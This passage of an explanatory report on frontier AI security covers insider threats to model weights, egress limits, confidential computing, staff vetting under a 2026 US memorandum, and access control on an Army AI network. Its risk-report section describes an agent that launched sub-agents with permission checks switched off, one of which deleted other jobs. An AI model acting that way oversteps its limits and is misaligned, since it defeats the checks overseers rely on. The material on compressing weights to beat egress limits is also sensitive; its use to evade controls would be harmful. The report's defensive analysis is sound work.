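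A second approver judges the reason for a request but usually doesn't see what the person does with the access. An engineer with a real test to run can give a true reason, get approval and copy the file during the session. Ding's job at Google required some of the material he took, so a second approver might well have let him open that material.

Approvers also get used to saying yes, as in the earlier example. A company can pick the approver at random, or occasionally send fake requests to see who approves them, but both take time and lose the company some goodwill.

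Two people who collude can approve each other's requests, and the risk of this depends heavily on the size of the group. As an illustration, if each of 40 engineers had an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal, there would be a 33% chance of at least one willing thief and a 6% chance of at least two. With 20 engineers, the chance of at least two falls to 1.7%. Halving the group cuts the risk of a willing pair by more than two-thirds, which is a good argument for the small numbers RAND recommends. These figures probably understate the danger from a foreign intelligence service, which can look for a second recruit once it has the first, and overstate the danger from ordinary thieves, who would have to find each other without giving themselves away.

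An administrator may be able to bypass the second-approval rule alone, because software enforces it and anyone who can change that software may be able to exempt an account. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews for some changes to its security code, assigns critical files to named teams, and requires cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files. Review still depends on the reviewer noticing that a small change to a settings file matters.

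From May 2025 to April 2026, a bad setting at Anthropic let the contractors who rate its models' answers use the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the companies that supplied them, took part in some 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, the setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so the gap produced no warnings. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It admitted that its February risk report had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting did not expose any weights, but an exemption from second approvals could go unnoticed in the same way, particularly if the exempt account's activity is not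 logged either.

### Egress limits and the size of the file

Most of the controls in ASL-3 are ordinary good practice at companies that take security seriously. Anthropic considers the egress limit more unusual and more experimental. The limit makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. A customer's conversation takes up only a few kilobytes, so a company can serve a great many customers through a connection that would be very slow for copying the model.

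The trillion-weight model from before takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An ordinary connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would move the file in 16,000 seconds. The table compares this with a limit of 50 gigabytes a day. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that the security team has a 2% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress.

| Amount to copy | Speed | Time needed | Chance that nobody notices in time |
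|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours | Over 99% |
| 2 terabytes | 50 gigabytes a day | 40 days | 45% |
| 500 gigabytes | 50 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 82% |

The first row leaves out the possibility that a sudden transfer of two terabytes might set off an alarm by itself. Anthropic also uses unusual traffic as a signal to block a suspected theft. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's public announcement, called the limits preliminary and said Anthropic hoped to lower them until copying a whole model undetected became very difficult. Anthropic found that setting the limits was useful early on because its engineers had to learn where data was leaving the company's systems and why.

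The third row, which assumes the rounding to four bits that RAND warned about, shows the main weakness. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can shrink considerably more than developers usually assume, so a limit based on the full size offers less protection than it appears to. They also studied three defences: making the model harder to compress, changing the weights often enough that they differ over the course of a slow theft, and watermarking the weights, as Mistral did with the model that leaked. They judged watermarking the most promising because it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. But a watermark doesn't slow a theft, so a developer still needs a tighter limit.

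A company can set a tighter limit if its products send out less data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day. That is perhaps 30 kilobytes, so a million users need about 30 gigabytes a day. If each user also listens to half an hour of modest-quality speech a day, the total rises to more than five terabytes, over twice the size of the weights. A company with a popular voice product therefore can't rely on a simple cap on the data leaving its customer-facing machines. It has to check what kind of data is leaving as well as how much.

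Anthropic also has to move the weights itself, because it runs the same model in several data centres. Each transfer needs a route that the egress limit doesn't block, and an insider may know those routes. In 2025 the company said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

An egress limit does little against someone with physical access to the machines, who can plug in a drive or remove one from a server without sending anything across the network. Brown and colleagues assume in their calculations that the attacker is not a physical insider. The defences against physical theft are encrypted drives whose keys are stored elsewhere, blocked ports, cameras, searches at the door and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. In 2025, Anthropic already had layered office security and procedures for destroying old drives. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*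 (2026), the company added the physical security of its own data centres to its published goals in October 2026, as it began to build more of them, and most of the wider list of improvements is due by July 2027.

### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt files on drives and data moving between machines. But a processor normally has to work on decrypted data, so the weights are unencrypted in memory whenever a model is running. An administrator who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory without opening the original file. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip.

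The hardware alone is not enough, because somebody could load a program into the protected area that simply copies the weights out. The system therefore has to check the software before it hands over the key to the weights:

1. The weights arrive at the machine encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key.
2. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
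3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation, and it proves that the fingerprint came from real hardware and not from a program pretending to be it.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of software that the developer has approved.
5. If both match, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.

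Encrypted computing would help most with cloud companies' staff, the people over whom Anthropic and its critic disagreed. A cloud administrator could restart or disconnect the machine but could not read the model, so Anthropic would depend less on how well its partners vet their staff. Encrypted computing would also restrict Anthropic's own engineers, who could run the approved software without seeing the weights.

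Encrypted computing has well-known weaknesses. Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe, so an approved program with a flaw may still leak data. An insider who can add a program to the approved list can also defeat the check, so changes to the list need the same second approvals as access to the weights. Someone who shares the machine may infer secrets from how long operations take or which parts of memory the chip uses. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges that physical tampering remains a problem.

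Cloud companies already sell confidential computing for ordinary data, and recent AI chips support it. Protecting a frontier model this way is harder because training and running one involves many chips, and every chip and every link between them has to be included. Researchers also need to look inside models to study and repair them, which the protected area prevents. More than 20 experts and officials consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the areas where progress matters most, which suggests that developers had not yet finished this work.

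It is unclear how far Anthropic uses confidential computing. It is not among the ten weight-security controls that ai.rud.is lists from the August risk report. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had seven candidates for ambitious security research in February 2026, including a study of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout the development of its models. By April it had chosen two others. It also passed over continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs and a trial in which all staff would use models through a controlled interface and never handle the raw weights. Anthropic may have pursued some of these elsewhere, but it has not announced results.

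Anthropic chose two projects, one of which checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This addresses sabotage more than theft, because it could reveal that someone had secretly replaced or altered a model. By October a prototype was running on Anthropic's live systems, and the company had found one harmless fault while building it.

The other was a small trial of working under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside. In May Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it said it had built prototypes, measured some of the loss of productivity and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on the accompanying physical security, which matters more for an isolated network than for most because the obvious way to steal data from one is to carry it out by hand.

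### What the 2026 risk report admits

The ten controls in the August report include second approvals, egress limits, hardware keys and approved software. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts must also prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. These are sensible measures against stolen credentials, and several would hinder an insider too. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The redactions are reasonable because publishing the gaps would help thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether second approval applies to everyone or has many exceptions.

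The report discloses more about monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent deleted them by mistake while trying to delete its own, but there is no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its automated review still did not cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

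For insider theft, this is probably the most worrying admission in the report, because copying a file is harder to notice than deleting one. Anthropic aims to have complete central records of its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Until then, an insider who knows which work goes unrecorded has an advantage that second approvals only partly remove.

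The report also says that contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Given the matching dates, this may be Anthropic's account of the Mythos access described earlier. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors.

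### The Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral Systems, the start-up now working with OpenAI, was only months old and taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme when it told Anthropic in October 2026 that it had broken into the company. Its researchers tried for several days to get in themselves and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, as well as the Slack channels mentioned earlier.

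Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It also shut down the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

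The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and the US government and the publicity is excellent advertising. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. According to Infobae, he thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic "could have done much better", but he also called connections to outside software a problem for every company.

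The intrusion is weak evidence for Infobae's view that the protection around the weights held, though that view may be right. Infobae argues that AI developers guard their models closely but pay salaries and sell licences with ordinary business software. There is no public sign that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so second approvals and egress limits may never have come into play. An egress limit around the weights would not have prevented the theft of a few hundred messages, and the requirement for partners to match Anthropic's security applies to companies that run its models, not to the supplier of its sales software.

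Compartmentation and monitoring were the controls that mattered. In October 2024 Anthropic had planned several clearance levels for sensitive material such as training techniques, with divisions to limit how far an attacker could spread. An intruder who starts in sales software should not be able to read discussions of unreleased models. Either the company had not finished this work by 2026 or staff were discussing such matters in places the divisions didn't cover. Monitoring detected some of the activity, but not soon enough to stop the agents from reading what they found.

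The stolen data could also help someone recruit an insider. A foreign intelligence service that knew employees' salaries and read their messages could look for people who felt underpaid or unhappy, and approach them while sounding like a colleague. An attack on the office software could therefore threaten the weights through someone who can request access to them. Anthropic says there are no signs that anyone besides Cathedral used these flaws.

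### What Google and OpenAI publish

GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took a different approach to security, recommending a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. This makes the target easier to compare with an outside scale than ASL-3 is, but outsiders can't tell from a recommended level which controls Google has in place.

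OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security for developing and releasing models that OpenAI rates as highly capable. OpenAI's most specific public measures are isolating its training systems and monitoring internal use, as described earlier. It has announced more on both than Anthropic, which was still planning its isolated environments in October and whose monitoring still had acknowledged gaps. Anthropic has stated more exactly which of its employees its promises exclude. It also publishes the wording of those promises and a log of revisions, which allowed critics to object to the May 2025 change.

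## Vetting AI company staff: the 2026 US directive and its limits

Anthropic's security promises don't cover employees who already work with its weights, and in 2026 the company chose not to pursue a project for continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. Any private company would struggle with such vetting because it cannot easily learn whether an engineer is deep in debt or in touch with a foreign intelligence service. Government investigators can look into both. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump told several US agencies to help AI companies with security, and the help they may offer includes vetting.

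### What the memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One paragraph, section 4(c), deals with protecting the most advanced American AI. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".

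These officials must develop the partnerships but can choose what they involve. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared intelligence on threats, joint tests of a company's defences, joint research and better protection for data centres, so an agency could comply by sharing intelligence without vetting anyone. The memorandum also does not specify which employees the government would vet, what standard it would use, or who would decide what to do about a bad result.

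| Provision | Who must act | Deadline | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships to protect frontier AI | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | 3 October 2026 | Companies may decline |
| Joint strategy with baseline AI security practices | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | 3 October 2026 | Sets practices for national security agencies |
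| Plan for computing facilities, some with high security | President's science adviser and budget director | 3 September 2026 | None directly |
| Classified annex | No official named | 3 September 2026 | Secret |
| Ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | Heads of national security agencies | None | Contractors and subcontractors can lose business |

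Only the last provision carries a penalty for companies. It enforces policies on AI that the government itself uses, such as a rule that no supplier may be able to switch off a system soldiers depend on. A company that refused help with vetting would not obviously break any of these policies.

Two months after the October deadline, no agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership with an AI company. One may exist anyway, since agencies rarely publicise counterintelligence work. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who led AI adoption at the NSA, thinks the government is offering AI companies contracts and security help because it can't build frontier models itself. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, thinks the main problem is the gap between the memorandum's text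 and how people expect this administration to use it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways for the United States to improve security at AI companies. It rated voluntary cooperation, the approach that section 4(c) takes, low on both security and the likelihood that companies would comply, although this approach burdens industry least. Standards imposed by Congress and enforced by a regulator rated highest on security but were also the most costly. Voluntary cooperation has a further drawback for vetting, because the companies most willing to accept help are probably those that already check their staff carefully.

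### A clearance or a narrower check

An ordinary commercial background check looks for a criminal record and confirms past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* sets out two ways to go further. The government could extend its security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run tailored checks that use parts of the clearance process without issuing a clearance.

To get a clearance, a researcher fills in long government forms and gives fingerprints. Investigators then examine their finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some people also take a polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and sweating during questioning. Lying on the forms can be a crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only their job. The company also needs a clearance, which requires approved premises and security officers to run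 the programme. A cleared company can bid for classified contracts and receive classified warnings about people trying to steal its models.

A tailored check might cover only links to foreign intelligence services. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government screen AI staff much as it already screens transport workers.

| | Government clearance | Tailored check |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | US citizens, with rare exceptions, who need classified information for their work | Potentially anyone with sensitive access, whatever their nationality |
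| Cost | Full investigations, approved premises and permanent security staff | Less per person, but agencies need staff to run the checks |
| Delay | Too slow for an emergency | Probably shorter, if agencies have enough investigators |
| Legal limits | Needs new authority to cover unclassified work at private companies | State privacy law, and less protection against discrimination claims |

There seem to be no public estimates of what either design would cost at an AI company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that existing clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a national security crisis. Companies could tolerate a slow procedure for a few dozen people who handle weights, but probably not for every new researcher.

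Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* rated the importance of government support for vetting at 24 on a scale from −10 to 100, about half the score of the top proposal. They disagreed about it more than about the average proposal. Vetting did better on cost-effectiveness, which the paper defines as importance divided by the effort required and again by the number of existing projects plus one. It scored 0.48 on that measure, compared with 0.02 for confidential computing, which the experts considered more important.

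North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", in which an accomplice keeps the employers' laptops running so that the workers appear to be in the country. Checking that an applicant is a real person who matches their documents should stop much of this, and does not require mental health records. Deeper checks are meant to find applicants who use their real identities but owe money, have a hidden relationship with a foreign agency or could come under pressure.

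California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, restricts how employers run such checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer who commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

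Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's disclosure rules for a few defined roles. Either change would protect investigators' sources, but if investigators confused a researcher with someone else, she might never learn why the company had moved her to another team.

### Five disloyal people among 5,000

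The chance of a mistake like that depends heavily on how rare disloyal employees are. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are disloyal, and its check catches 90% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 2% of loyal ones. No real vetting programme is known to be this accurate.

| | Disloyal | Loyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | 99.9 | 104.4 |
| Cleared | 0.5 | 4,895.1 | 4,895.6 |

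The check flags about 104 people, of whom four or five are disloyal. A flagged employee has about a 4% chance of being disloyal, even though the check catches 90% of disloyal employees. In general, if a share *b* of staff is disloyal and the check catches a share *s* of them while wrongly flagging a share *f* of the rest, the chance that a flagged person is disloyal is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). To raise that chance to 50% in this example, the company would have to cut the share of loyal staff it wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.09%.

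An employee who passes the check has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disloyal, but there is a 41% chance that the check misses at least one of the five disloyal people, if it catches or misses each one independently. The company therefore still needs second approvals, egress limits and logs for people who have passed.

Whether the check is worth running depends on what happens to the 104 people it flags. If the company dismisses them, it loses about 100 loyal people to remove four or five disloyal ones. If it interviews them and reads their logs more closely for a month, the burden is bearable. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about four disloyal and two loyal people flagged, provided that its mistakes were independent of those in the first. Often they wouldn't be, because two checks that both count foreign relatives would both flag the same loyal person with a brother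 in Beijing.

Vetting fewer people leaves a company with fewer flags to investigate, though each flag is no more likely to be right. RAND suggests that about 100 people should have the more limited kind of weight access at SL3. If the share of disloyal staff is the same in that group, the check would wrongly flag about two people, few enough for a company to investigate properly. Just Security similarly recommends basic screening for most staff, a review of foreign contacts for those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge, and the closest scrutiny for the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards.

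Repeated vetting can catch changes after hiring, which matters because Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. But each round can also wrongly flag loyal staff. If a yearly check wrongly flagged a random 2% of them each time, almost 10% would be flagged at least once within five years.

Polygraph tests do far worse than the check in this example. In a 2003 review of the research, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A fairly accurate polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. At those rates, the company with 5,000 staff would flag about 800 loyal people to find four disloyal ones. If examiners made the test lenient enough to fail only about 40 of the 10,000, eight of the ten spies would pass.

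Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two polygraph tests while spying. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who worked for Cuba, also passed one. Companies should not treat a pass as evidence of loyalty, though a polygraph may still deter some people or frighten them into confessing.

### Whether to employ foreign nationals

Some officials would rather restrict access by nationality than assess people individually. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covered the company's foreign employees. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models, according to reporting that Just Security cites, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected. The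 Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on the two models on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on another company's next model.

The main argument for restrictions is that a foreign government has power over its citizens that vetting can't measure. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January on a senators' letter about US national laboratories, which had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years. The senators wrote that these numbers can overwhelm the Energy Department's counterintelligence screeners, that vetting can't identify which scientists have ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the party can tell its 98 million members to steal foreign know-how. They also cited Chinese laws that require citizens to help the intelligence services, and the intimidation of Chinese people abroad.

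This argument is serious because a loyal researcher with parents in China could face a threat that no interview would have predicted. But it is a stronger case for limiting permissions and requiring second approvals for anyone with access to weights than for a ban. A government's ability to pressure someone isn't evidence that it has done so, and the senators' figure is the number of people with access, not the number who stole anything. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who is vulnerable, since a naturalised American may have just as many relatives abroad.

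American AI companies would struggle without foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. By another count, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China recruits AI researchers through state programmes, so an American ban could send people with valuable know-how to China, the country it was meant to hinder.

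Spies in American agencies have mostly been US citizens, including Ames, Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the Defense Department, which covered Americans who had spied since 1947, found that most were citizens by birth. It also found that naturalised citizens and people with foreign ties had become more common among them since 1990, so it is reasonable to ask about foreign ties. These cases provide little evidence about foreign nationals, though, because American agencies rarely give them access to secrets.

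Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin. It makes an exception when a statute or executive order imposes a security requirement that the person has not met. A company therefore has a stronger legal defense when it rejects someone for lacking a required clearance than when it acts on its own suspicion. A voluntary check under NSPM-11 may not qualify for the exception. A check can also affect groups unequally even if nationality is not one of its criteria. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 staff grew up abroad and, because the check counts foreign contacts, they receive 80 of the 100 wrong flags. A loyal employee who grew up abroad would then be six times as likely to be flagged as one who grew up in the United States.

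Export law offers a compromise that defence and chip companies have used for decades. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies handle this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and how the company screens staff. One set of arms export rules accepts screening for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there, and nationality alone does not bar access under those rules.

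Such a plan is harder to apply to AI because a model can produce controlled information on request. Companies in other industries log who opens stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI companies instead log what employees ask models and what the models answer. If someone needs a licence, the company must apply for that person individually and keep them off the controlled work until the government decides. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but none covers Chinese citizens, and the government's policy under the arms rules is to refuse them licences. A company might therefore have to keep Chinese staff off tests designed to draw out weapons information while letting them use its models for other work.

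These rules also treat permanent residents much like citizens, so they would not have restricted Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room. His lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020.

### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twins from Virginia, got jobs at a federal contractor although a basic search of public records would have revealed their criminal convictions. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into government and private computers. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years. The Justice Department's press release, *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, named both men and identified the State Department as a target.

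Sohaib had committed some of these offences as an insider. While working as a State Department contractor, he looked up personal details of colleagues and of the federal agent investigating him, according to Information Age's *Double trouble*. He also tried to hide a device for intercepting wireless traffic inside a wall of a department building, but broke it.

About a decade later, both brothers worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Opexus later said it had run extensive background checks before hiring them, as Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, but acknowledged that the checks had not gone deep enough. The convictions were public, so Opexus could have found them without a clearance investigation, a polygraph or secret intelligence. Screening for previous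 convictions for breaking into government computers would also produce few wrong flags, because very few loyal applicants have one.

On 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal workplace discrimination agency. Sohaib found it in the commission's database, which Opexus maintained, and somebody then used it to enter the person's email account without permission. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* summarises this evidence from Sohaib's trial. The database held the password in readable form. If Opexus had stored only a scrambled version, as is standard practice, Sohaib would have had no usable password to pass on.

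After discovering Sohaib's conviction, Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. It cut off Sohaib's access during the call but forgot Muneeb's. According to Sims, Muneeb had locked other users out of a database and begun deleting it within six minutes. He later asked an AI chatbot how to clear the system's logs. The roughly 96 deleted databases held US government information, including records of Freedom of Information Act requests. Information Age reports that he was active on the network for 56 minutes, while the Justice Department describes deletions over several hours.

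Opexus could have prevented this by closing both accounts before the meeting started. Its checks had failed months or years earlier, but it knew about the conviction when it dismissed the brothers, so it had good reason to expect trouble. Requiring someone other than the twins to approve any database deletion would also have helped.

A grand jury indicted the brothers on 13 November 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He has since tried to withdraw the plea, writing to the court from prison that his lawyer was ineffective. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, for which he faces up to 21 years in prison.

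The court originally planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without naming either brother. Neither appears to have been sentenced by early December.

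## AI tools inside government: the Army's battlefield network and a public chatbot at CISA

In September 2025, the US Army was testing a battlefield network on which anyone with a valid account could open everything. Better vetting, which would have kept the Akhter brothers out of Opexus, would therefore not have protected it.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace the software that Army commanders use to track their forces, direct artillery, and manage supplies and airspace. *Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes its four layers: radios and satellite links, computers and storage, a common pool of data, and the applications that soldiers see. The AI models draw on the common data. In an exercise in autumn 2025, a model that the 4th Infantry Division had trained on wrecked vehicles identified a "tank" in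 drone video, which prompted a request for artillery fire. A person checked the target before anyone fired.

In July 2025, the Army awarded the prototype contract, worth about $100 million, to Anduril, which makes drones and military software. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* reports that the company had six partners, including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir, and 11 months to deliver. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

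### What the Army's memo found

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, was also the prototype's authorizing official, the person who judges whether a system is safe enough to operate. In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, he wrote of the prototype, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report.

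Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or task, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The prototype checked who the user was, which is the first of the four steps a request should pass through, but skipped the second and the last. A soldier could therefore have read classified plans unrelated to his job without leaving a record.

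The network also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed review. Code scanners commonly flag harmless problems, so not all of the unreviewed flaws were exploitable, but nobody could know which ones were without checking.

These faults made one another worse. A flaw in a supply application would normally expose only supply records, but in a network without internal boundaries it could also expose the intelligence reports. Without logs, the Army might never discover the intrusion. Chiulli thought an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access", and he wanted the Army to treat the system as very high risk. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, written for Breaking Defense, which first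 obtained the memo, Pomerleau reports that Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

Nobody has reported that a user or intruder exploited these weaknesses. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because the system had no logs. However, there was also little to exploit yet, since the first live-fire test, later that month, involved only one observer and one gun.

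### Why permissions have to follow the data

Merging the data has a military purpose. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a press briefing transcript, Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division described the cell that clears airspace before artillery fires. Each specialist in the cell has "a tool, a box, that talks to another box", and may be the only one who knows how to work it. Ellis wanted a single system whose data anybody could use anywhere on the battlefield.

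The separate machines were slow, but they provided crude compartmentation, because access to the supply machine did not let someone read the data on the intelligence machine. When the Army puts both sets of data in one place, it needs another way to limit who can read each set.

Suppose a sergeant orders fuel for a battalion and has a Secret clearance. He asks an AI assistant which of the battalion's vehicles will need fuel tomorrow, and where. The assistant searches the common data for anything that might help, including these records:

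| Record | Labels on the record | May the assistant use it for him? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel levels in the battalion's vehicles | Unclassified; supply staff; his battalion | Yes |
| The battalion's route for tomorrow | Secret; planning and supply staff; his battalion | Yes |
| Another brigade's plan of attack | Secret; planning staff; other brigade | No, wrong job and unit |
| An informant's report of mines on the route | Secret; intelligence staff | No, wrong job |
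| Satellite images of enemy positions | Top Secret; intelligence staff | No, wrong job and clearance too low |

If the system checks only his login, the assistant can read all five. It might advise him to send the fuel trucks around a village because a local informant has seen mines there. The sergeant never asked for the informant's report, and he may repeat the advice in an order that dozens of people read. If he had opened the report, he would have seen its classification marking, but the assistant's answer may not have one.

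Attribute-based access control prevents this by letting a user read a record only if his clearance is at least as high as the record's classification and the record's labels allow his job and unit. The system has to apply this rule before the model reads anything, because a model that has read a secret may reveal it even if instructed not to. The assistant also has to search with the sergeant's permissions, not broader ones of its own.

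NSA's *Data Pillar*, guidance for the US military, describes applying such controls down to individual fields within a record. The sergeant could then see that a road was closed but not who had reported the mines.

This approach depends on accurate labels. In one of the NSA's scenarios, somebody labels a sensitive dataset as public, and an automatic check catches the mistake. If a network held ten million records and 99.9% were labelled correctly, 10,000 would still be mislabelled. Labels that are too strict can also be dangerous, since they might hide a minefield's location from a driver. A sergeant who takes over from a wounded officer needs that officer's permissions immediately, so the Army probably needs an emergency override that records every use.

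Labels would limit how much the sergeant could sell and how much an enemy could learn from a captured tablet, but they would not stop him from selling his own battalion's route, which he is entitled to see. By May 2026 the division was using more than 2,500 devices in an exercise. If each had, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of ending up with an unauthorized person while still logged in, there would be a 92% chance of losing at least one this way, which would be enough to expose everything under the rules Chiulli found.

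### The replies and the repairs

The Army and the companies mostly argued that the memo was out of date. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army sort the flaws by urgency and reduce them. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, Garciga said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work.

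Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but Chiulli's complaint was about the combined system and the other companies' applications running on it.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific explanation, saying the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype lacked (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). He also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. His account is plausible, because a company can switch on existing permissions and logging much faster than it can write them. But it also means the prototype had been running without them, and it doesn't address the flaws in other companies' code.

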